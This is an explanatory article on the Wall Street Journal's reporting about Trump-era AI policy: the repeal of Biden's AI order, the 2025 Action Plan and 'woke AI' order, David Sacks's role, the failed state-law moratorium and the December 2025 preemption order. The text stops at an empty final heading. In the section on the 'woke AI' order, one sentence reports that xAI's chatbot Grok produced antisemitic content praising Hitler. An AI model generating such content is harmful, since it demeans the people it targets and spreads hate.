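# The Wall Street Journal on Trump's AI policy and the effort to override state AI laws

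## The newspaper, the dispute over state AI laws and the repeal of Biden's order

The Wall Street Journal is an American daily newspaper that covers business, finance and politics. Since January 2025 it has reported and commented on the artificial intelligence (AI) policy of President Donald Trump's second administration. That policy aims, among other things, to remove the federal rules for AI developers set by Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, and to keep states from enforcing their own. Trump achieved the first aim on the day he took office, with one line in a long executive order (a president's written instruction to federal agencies). The second needs an act of Congress, and by the end of 2025 Congress had twice declined to pass one.

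Rupert Murdoch bought the Journal and its publisher, Dow Jones, in 2007 for $5 billion, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Dow Jones is a unit of News Corp, the Murdoch family's publishing company. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that the paper had 4,827,000 subscriptions in the spring quarter of 2026, all but about 360,000 of them digital-only. A large share of its readers work in business, and News Corp (2026) attributed the growth in digital subscriptions early that year to enterprise subscriptions, which companies buy for their employees.

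The Journal's news and opinion pages have separate staffs and editors. Nieman Lab's *The Wall Street Journal says it wants to help readers identify opinion* (2021) repeats an old joke at the paper that subscribers get two newspapers for the price of one, a business-focused newsroom's and a right-leaning opinion section's. In July 2020, some 280 of the paper's journalists asked the publisher for a clearer line between the two. The editorial board replied that the signers' "anxieties aren't our responsibility", according to the text reproduced in Roush's *WSJ edtorial board responds to letter from newsroom* (2020). A Journal editorial on state AI laws is therefore evidence of the editorial board's views, not of the reporters' findings.

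Journal articles also appear on brokerage sites under the name "Dow Jones" instead of the newspaper's title, because Dow Jones Newswires, a service for financial firms, distributes them. For example, the online broker Tiger Brokers carried the July 2025 report *White House Prepares Executive Order Targeting 'Woke AI'* (Ramkumar and Linskey, 2025) under the Dow Jones name.

### The state laws

Congress had passed no general AI law when Trump returned to office, and the law firm Davis Polk (2025) expected this to lead to more state legislation. Colorado, California and Utah had already passed AI laws, and in 2024 state legislators had introduced more than 30 other bills that would apply to private organizations. Two laws that regulate different things became symbols of the dispute.

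Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about a person's job, loan, housing, schooling, insurance or medical care. As enacted, it required developers of these systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which means unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait such as race or age. Businesses using the systems also had to assess their effects, tell people when a system played a part in a decision about them, and offer a way to appeal. The legislature later delayed the act's start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026.

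California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses the risk that frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, could contribute to a catastrophe. The largest developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting such risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns. It is mostly a disclosure law, and developers don't need a permit from California to release a model.

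Large developers generally wanted one national set of rules instead of separate rules in each state. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025, but its rival Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed. Axios (2025) reported that companies had been asking the federal government to focus on specific risks and work out how existing laws already apply to AI.

State officials wanted to keep the power to act on AI as long as Congress did not, and the disagreement did not follow party lines. In *How Trump's Bid to Crush State AI Laws Splits His Own Party*, Tim Griffin, the Republican attorney general of Arkansas, told TIME that he understood the fear of killing the goose that laid the golden egg. "But we also need to make sure the goose doesn't attack us," he added.

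### Preemption and executive orders

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause naming the kind of state rule it displaces. It can also do so by implication, when a court finds that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or enters a field that Congress has reserved to the federal government. A federal agency can preempt state law by issuing a rule, but only if Congress has authorized it to make that rule.

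An executive order binds the agencies that answer to the president, but it cannot by itself repeal a state law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Even if a president condemns a state AI law, it stays enforceable until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

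A president can direct federal agencies to put pressure on states, as Trump did in his executive order of December 11, 2025 (the December order). The think tank CSIS, in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, identified the order's main instruments: an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, steps to withhold money under BEAD, the federal broadband grant program of about $42 billion, and a call for federal legislation. Each instrument depends on some other source of law. The task force needs a legal ground that a judge will accept, and a condition on a grant has to fit the statute that created the grant.

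Alasdair Phillips-Robins, in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), described the order as a list of tasks for agencies that "doesn't really do anything by itself" beyond putting political pressure on Congress and the states. According to the same discussion, Colorado's act is the only state law the order names, but SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another disclosure law for frontier developers, were also likely targets, and most legal commentators expected the administration to struggle in court. Jipping and Malcolm (2025) expressed doubts from the right in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, writing in the conservative Daily Signal that they hoped Trump's approach would respect federalism, the constitutional division of power between Washington and the states.

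Executive orders are also easy to undo, because the next president can revoke them with a signature. Biden's AI policy ended quickly because it rested largely on one.

### Timeline

The main events from December 2024 to the middle of 2026 were these:

- **December 5, 2024:** Trump names the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and crypto, informally the "AI czar".
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's AI order.
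- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs order 14179, which sets a new AI policy and calls for an action plan.
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strike a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (the moratorium) from the budget bill.
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy.
- **August 28, 2025:** Colorado postpones its AI Act to June 30, 2026.
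- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53 in California.
- **Early December 2025:** Congressional negotiators leave a preemption clause out of the annual defense bill.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs the December order.
- **March 2026:** Sacks leaves the post of AI czar.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order on the vetting of advanced AI systems.

### What Biden's order required

No Journal report of the repeal turned up in open searches, though the paper may have run one. This account therefore relies on the texts of the orders and other outlets' reports from the same week.

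Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of its 36 pages in the Federal Register assign work to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines, assessing risks and running pilot projects. Section 4.2 affected private developers most directly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control.

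Such a company had to keep the government informed about its training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and what it had done in response. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

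Until the Commerce Department defined the criteria more precisely, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for biology was lower because of concern about weapons, since a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. For computing clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the general threshold for a model.

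Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) said the order required developers to share safety-test results with the government before the systems "were released to the public". Biden's White House had described the order in much the same way. But section 4.2 required reports "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline tied to a release. It also gave the government no power to hold a model back, so developers that filed their reports did not need federal approval, although the summary could be read to imply that they did.

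The reporting requirement was also not fully settled. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

### The revocation and order 14179

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of his inauguration, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148. The AI order is item (ggg) on a list of 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The opening section justifies the revocations as a whole by criticizing diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". It does not mention AI, so the document doesn't explain the administration's objections to Biden's AI policy.

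The repeal was more symbolic than practical. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), called it a "symbolic mark" and said that what would come next was unclear. Agencies had already finished much of the work Biden assigned them. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the privacy association IAPP that this work would probably stay in place unless agencies moved to replace it. The developers' reporting duty, however, was meant to continue, and the repeal removed its basis.

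Trump gave the reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order is about a page and a half long. It sets a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance" and assigns officials three tasks.

Trump's order first called for an action plan within 180 days from the president's science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto. The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, a day after the deadline. The same three officials were to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that hindered the new policy. The agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use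 and buy AI. It imposes no duties on developers and does not mention state laws.

In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) covered the signing for the Associated Press under a headline that stressed AI "free from ideological bias". That phrase appears only in the order's statement of purpose. The order does not define bias or mention it in its instructions to officials. At the ceremony, Sacks instead said the aim was "to make America the world capital in artificial intelligence".

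The two January orders are easy to confuse, and the White House itself later blurred the difference. In the opening of the December order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" order 14179, the order of January 23. He had in fact revoked Biden's order on January 20, by including it in that day's list. Order 14179 states in its first section that it revokes "certain existing AI policies", but it contains no clause that cancels Biden's order, and it later refers to that order as already revoked. The error has no legal effect, but an article that dates the repeal to January 23 probably repeats it.

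The repeal of Biden's order left existing state laws in place, and states remained free to do more. Eight months later, California passed SB 53, which defined a frontier model by the same threshold Biden had used, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers that no longer had to report to the federal government now had duties under California law, which a president could not revoke.

The administration returned to the issue of testing advanced models in 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on it that spring but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. The Hill reported that he told reporters the order "could've been a blocker" in the race with China. Politico traced the delay to a warning from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. About two weeks later Trump signed a nearly identical text. The one important change, according to Politico's *Trump’s AI order is a blow against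 laissez-faire* (2026), cut the time for vetting a system from 90 days to 30. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, judged the order a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's because it provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, although the order disclaims any mandatory regime.

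## Reports from unnamed officials: David Sacks and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

On July 17, 2025, six days before the White House published the AI Action Plan, the Journal's Ramkumar and Linskey reported that White House officials were preparing an executive order for Trump to sign. The order would target technology companies whose AI models the officials considered "woke". The reporters attributed this to unnamed "people familiar with the matter", later "the people" or "some of the people", and did not say how many there were or where they worked. These sources could have been White House staff, lobbyists, or employees of a company that had seen a draft. The White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and a spokeswoman for its Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to comment.

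The sources named David Sacks, the AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser for AI, as architects of the order. They said both men were troubled by chatbots that some conservatives consider liberal. The reporters cited Google's Gemini, which had drawn a black George Washington and racially diverse Nazis. The sources expected Trump to issue several orders the following week. One would require AI companies with federal contracts to be politically neutral, and another would promote exports of American chips and AI tools. The reporters also expected a push for faster data-center permits and more energy production.

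Trump signed three orders on July 23, the day the plan came out, so readers could soon compare the forecasts with the texts.

### The order on "woke AI"

The neutrality order is Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars it from manipulating its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

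The order instructs the heads of agencies and does not directly bind companies. Its opening section calls for the government to be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work. A company takes on the duty by signing a federal contract, and the duty covers the model the agency buys. If the company breaks those terms and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge it for taking the model out of service.

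Ramkumar and Linskey had written that the order would require AI companies with federal contracts to "be politically neutral and unbiased". They were right that it would cover federal contracts, but it sets a standard for a model, not for a company's politics or the products it sells elsewhere. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is closer to their wording. It recommends that the government contract only with developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

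The reporters also predicted that the order could have far-reaching effects because nearly all major technology companies want the government as a customer. That is plausible, since a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for federal agencies. But the signed order gives vendors considerable leeway. The White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance, which had to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The guidance also had to allow for technical limitations and make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. Developers may build in partisan judgments if the user asks for them or can readily find them. The July 17 article mentioned none of these provisions, so its readers had reason to expect a stricter rule than the one Trump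 signed.

The reporters also wrote that some in the industry could see the order as favoring certain companies. Elon Musk's company xAI had made being "anti-woke" a priority, although its chatbot Grok had recently produced antisemitic content praising Hitler. The reporters noted that Musk and Sacks were close friends and former colleagues, and that Musk had left the administration after a public feud with Trump.

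The Journal wrote that Anthropic "could also be seen as more liberal" because it had hired several top officials from the Biden administration, but did not say who saw it that way. It cited "some of the people" for the claim that Anthropic had become a target for criticism from Sacks and other officials because it had opposed the administration on chip exports and AI regulation. The article gives one sentence to the company's reply that its actions are not politically motivated. The signed order names no developer, though its example of a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings recalls the complaints about Gemini.

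### Exports and data centers

The export forecast was accurate, even in a detail that would have been hard to guess. Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and that target particular countries or regions. Packages the department selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk.

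The Journal's sources had said the administration would use organizations like the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods. The order cites the statute under which the bank lends but does not name the bank. The Action Plan names it in a passage that the think tank IAPS quotes in *Promoting the Stack*. The packages must still comply with export controls, so the order does not itself loosen the limits on selling advanced chips abroad.

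The forecast about data centers was much vaguer. Ramkumar and Linskey wrote only that faster permits and energy production were "expected to be a focus", and cited no source. Trump and Sacks had celebrated investments in such projects in Pittsburgh that week, so the reporters could have predicted this with little inside knowledge.

Trump did sign an order on the subject, Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It applies to data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and to the equipment and energy infrastructure they depend on. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar. Agencies must look for ways to exempt qualifying projects from lengthy environmental reviews, and the Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to make federal land available.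 The order also directs the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The article had not mentioned land, subsidies or the revocation of an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed in his last week in office.

### The Action Plan and the states

According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan is 28 pages long and contains more than 90 policy actions, and its main staff drafter was Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office. A week before publication, Axios (2025) reported that the plan would be largely about messaging a hands-off, pro-growth approach to AI. That describes the section on regulation well, but the plan also calls for substantial government work, including research into why AI models produce particular outputs, guidelines for testing models, and a hub at the Labor Department to study AI's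 effect on jobs.

The July 17 article gave no indication of what the plan would recommend about state laws. The plan's text in AGORA says that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". It adds that the government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The passage doesn't define "burdensome" or "prudent".

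Two recommendations put this into practice. The budget office is to work with agencies that have discretionary AI-related funding so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit awards if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, is to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its own duties, which could lead to an attempt to preempt those rules.

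Opponents called the funding recommendation the ten-year moratorium under a different name, Route Fifty reported in *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025). The comparison exaggerates the recommendation's legal effect. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws, whereas the plan left every state law in force and applied only to money that agencies already had discretion to withhold. But the opponents had a point about the aim. Three weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium, the administration was trying to discourage the same laws without a vote in Congress, and it returned to the idea in the December order.

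The article did not mention this passage, which was not an error, since it covered a different measure. Ramkumar and Linskey's sources may not have known about the passage or may have seen no reason to bring it up. But a reader who relied on the article as a preview of the plan would have missed the part that mattered most to state legislators.

### Sacks in office

Open searches found no Journal articles on Sacks's appointment, his role in chip sales to China or his departure, although the paper may have published some. Other outlets covered all three.

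Trump chose Sacks on December 5, 2024, as Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune. Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. He held the post for about 14 months, and some asked how he could still be within the limit, including The Verge in *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026), a story reposted by the Institute for Family Studies. The limit counts days worked, however, and Mitchell (2026) noted in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks's days were not consecutive. An official who works two and a half days a week reaches 130 days in a year.

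Chip exports were a large part of Sacks's job. Ramkumar and Linskey credited Sacks and Krishnan with leading an effort to speed up sales of high-performance Nvidia chips to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Two days before their article, Sacks had defended a decision to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. He argued in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) that the United States was not selling China its "latest and greatest chips" and that the sales would take business from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

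The argument depends on Chinese companies wanting the chips. In December 2025 Trump also approved sales of the more powerful H200, a step Sacks had backed. Within days Sacks was less sure it would work, saying "They're rejecting our chips," according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

Sacks's investments drew more criticism than his arguments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that policies he promoted stood to benefit his own technology holdings and his friends. Sacks answered that the article strung together anecdotes that did not support its headline, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because an official can comply with the rules for special government employees, which permit outside work, and still make decisions that raise the value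 of what he owns. Proving that the holdings influenced a decision would take evidence of his reasons for making it.

The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of corporate influence in government, made a similar case in 2026. It cited a May 2025 deal allowing the Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, and said Sacks had negotiated it. When the Journal's July 2025 article raised the possibility of favoritism, it mentioned Sacks's friendship with Musk but not his own investments.

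Sacks announced his own departure on Bloomberg Television on March 26, 2026. He said he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. Earlier that month he had called for the United States to "declare victory and get out" of the war with Iran, a rare public break with the administration, but Reuters gave no evidence that this led to his departure. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. According to the Revolving Door Project, 12 of the panel's 13 members were industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI.

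Sacks remained a public opponent of AI regulation. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" and quoted him as saying that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". His quarrel with Anthropic also continued. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and set off new calls for AI reform, Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

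### The vetting order of May 2026

Sacks had been out of office for two months when he helped delay an order on advanced AI models. The administration had begun work on the order after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model.

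The Journal covered the postponement on May 21, the day Trump was due to sign. Its article, as summarized in PYMNTS's *President Trump Delays AI Executive Order Over Competitiveness Concerns*, described an order that would have asked companies to give the government a preview of new models before release. The order would also have set up a voluntary clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find and fix security flaws in unreleased models. The Journal reported that Trump cited the race with China as his reason for the delay and that the White House would reschedule the signing. The summary does not mention Sacks, though the full article may.

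Other outlets described Sacks as a key figure in these events. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks "hated" the order. Axios also reported that Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* cited several people, including a senior White House official. One source cautioned that Sacks was not the only obstacle, because other industry leaders also objected. Sacks did not respond to a request for comment for that article.

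A day later, Fortune (2026) credited the last-minute push to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, but said without qualification that Sacks had "successfully mounted a last-ditch lobbying effort" to derail the signing. It relied on "press accounts" for Sacks's call to Trump. It also noted the industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting.

Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the postponement. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, Cameron (2026) explained in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Williams (2026) described the process as voluntary in *Trump's new AI executive order*. Opponents had got the review shortened from the 90 days in the earlier draft, but they had not stopped the order. The Journal's report that the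 White House would reschedule the signing proved more accurate than headlines calling the order derailed. The administration later finalized the framework for sharing models, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

### The limits of unnamed sources

Unnamed sources are most useful when they describe a document that the public will eventually see. The detail about the Export-Import Bank suggests that at least one of Ramkumar and Linskey's sources knew the administration's plans well. That makes the rest of their account more credible, but it does not confirm the claim that Sacks and Krishnan designed the "woke AI" order. The published order carries only the president's signature, so it doesn't show who designed it. Sacks's allies or critics might exaggerate his role, depending on whether the order was popular, and readers can't allow for that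 bias without knowing which group a source belongs to.

Claims about influence are even harder to check. Several outlets reported that Sacks spoke to Trump before the May postponement, and he probably did. But the outlets may have talked to the same few people, so their reports are not necessarily independent evidence. Even a source who knew about the call could only estimate how much it influenced Trump, who had also heard from Musk and Zuckerberg and, by one account, already disliked regulation.

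## Reports of votes and signed orders: the failed moratorium and the December 2025 order

The Senate records its votes and the Federal Register prints the president's orders, so readers can check news reports about them without knowing who the reporters' sources were. The Journal covered both the moratorium's defeat in July 2025 and the signing of the December order. Readers without a subscription see its reporting on the moratorium mainly through findings and quotations in other outlets. They can learn some of what the reporters found this way, but they can't tell what the full articles left out.

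### The moratorium in Congress

House Republicans added the ten-year moratorium to Trump's tax and budget bill in May 2025, while the Energy and Commerce Committee was working on it. The brief clause covered state and local governments. Fortune (2025) reported that it surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments, and that Senate procedure might keep it out of the final bill. The House passed the bill later that month. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

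The Senate was using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Each provision must mainly concern federal spending or revenue, so a plain ban on state laws does not qualify. In early June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a version that would deny federal broadband funds to states that regulated AI. *Ted Cruz can’t get all Republicans to back his fight* (Brodkin, 2025) reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided on June 21 that this version needed only a simple majority.

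The House text would have preempted state AI laws outright, while Cruz's version would have let a state keep enforcing its laws if it gave up the money. Cruz said the condition applied only to new funding. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the measure, said in *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* that most experts thought it endangered all $42.5 billion of BEAD. If they were right, states that enforced their AI laws would have risked much more money than Cruz suggested.

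Many opponents were Republicans. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported the bill but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, planned advertisements to remind conservative viewers that Cruz himself had expressed alarm about AI "going rogue". Supporters replied that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

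On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been a leading critic. Their deal cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and commercial use of a person's name or likeness. Blackburn wanted to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

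A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that laws protecting people from AI necessarily burden AI, so the exemptions might not cover the laws Blackburn cared about. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market R Street Institute, took a more favorable view, arguing that the new wording only clarified an existing exemption for laws that apply to everyone, whether or not they use AI. Courts would have had to decide what "undue" meant, so Blackburn could not be sure that the ELVIS Act was exempt.

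The deal lasted about a day. According to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the legal research group LawAI published an analysis on Sunday night that raised the same problem. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday. Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. Late on Monday she dropped the compromise and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. In a statement quoted by Reason, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

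The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 early on July 1, during a 27-hour session. It then passed the bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House approved the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*.

The lopsided vote makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Cruz endorsed the amendment only once he saw that he had lost, and two days earlier a five-year ban had seemed to have a chance. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. Blackburn's objections give that guess some support, since they concerned children and artists rather than extreme risks.

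### What the Journal reported about the defeat

Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) cites the Journal's report that Bannon had helped fuel the opposition. Woolf quotes Bannon complaining to the Journal, on the night the compromise collapsed, about letting "these tech bros" go unregulated for a decade.

Other reporting supports the Journal's account. An Associated Press story on Cheddar, *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, described how Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators. Davis also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cruz. However, Bannon and Davis had an interest in claiming credit, and the legal analysis gave Blackburn a separate reason to withdraw. Her statement fits both explanations because it mentioned the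 children and creators the exemptions were meant to protect, as well as the conservatives Bannon spoke for. The claim that Bannon "helped" is consistent with these other causes.

After the vote, an Amazon spokesperson told the Journal that federal rules would "establish consistent standards", according to PYMNTS.

In August 2025 the Journal reported on Leading the Future, a new super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the Journal said the group hoped to copy Fairshake, a pro-cryptocurrency political network that had helped elect the industry's supporters and defeat its skeptics. Josh Vlasto, a Fairshake spokesman, had joined the new group, which had $100 million to spend. Woolf puts the total for two new super PACs at $200 million and lists Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen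 Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among their backers.

The comparison with Fairshake proved reasonably accurate. In 2026 CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. That record doesn't prove the money decided the races, because a committee can choose candidates who are already likely to win.

### The defense bill and the leaked draft

Republican leaders tried again in the fall with the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, which makes it a convenient place for measures that might fail on their own. On November 18, Trump called for a federal AI standard in the defense bill or another bill. The next day, the administration circulated a six-page draft executive order, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", according to *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting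 State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025).

Transformer's *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI* published the full text and credited The Information, Reuters and Semafor with earlier reports. It also noted that the draft's main constitutional argument against state laws closely resembled one Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. A White House official told FedScoop that discussion of orders not yet announced was "speculation".

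The administration then appeared to pause the order while Congress considered the defense bill, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). A bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block state laws, warning of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Negotiators left preemption out of the final bill.

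On December 8 Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week. In a post quoted by StateScoop, he wrote that companies could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". Neither Colorado's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires such approval. At the signing three days later, Trump promised "a central source of approval", but the order does not create one.

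### What the December order does

The order begins by acknowledging that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. Until that standard exists, the order gives federal agencies several ways to pressure states.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The order suggests two main arguments. The first is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against it or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's pork rules in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The second argument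 is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, which is difficult to show because few federal rules on AI exist.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, identify those it considered onerous and refer suitable targets to the task force.

**Federal money.** The Commerce Department also had 90 days to set new conditions on BEAD. As far as federal law allows, states with laws on the department's list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they pay to build broadband networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. The BEAD condition covers less money than critics thought Cruz's version did, but Congress had declined to enact that version five months earlier. A state could cite this in court to argue that the administration was imposing a condition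 Congress had rejected.

The December 2025 order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require a model to alter truthful answers. The FCC would need authority from Congress to set such a standard, and the FTC's statement would not bind courts.

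The order directed Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a bill to preempt state AI laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI. Commersant's *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation* lists these exemptions among the main changes from the November draft.

The exemptions apply only to the proposed bill. The section on the task force does not repeat them, so the order does not forbid a lawsuit against a state's child-safety law. NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* reports that Sacks suggested at the signing that the administration would not fight such laws, but the administration could change its position.

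### "Override" and "punish"

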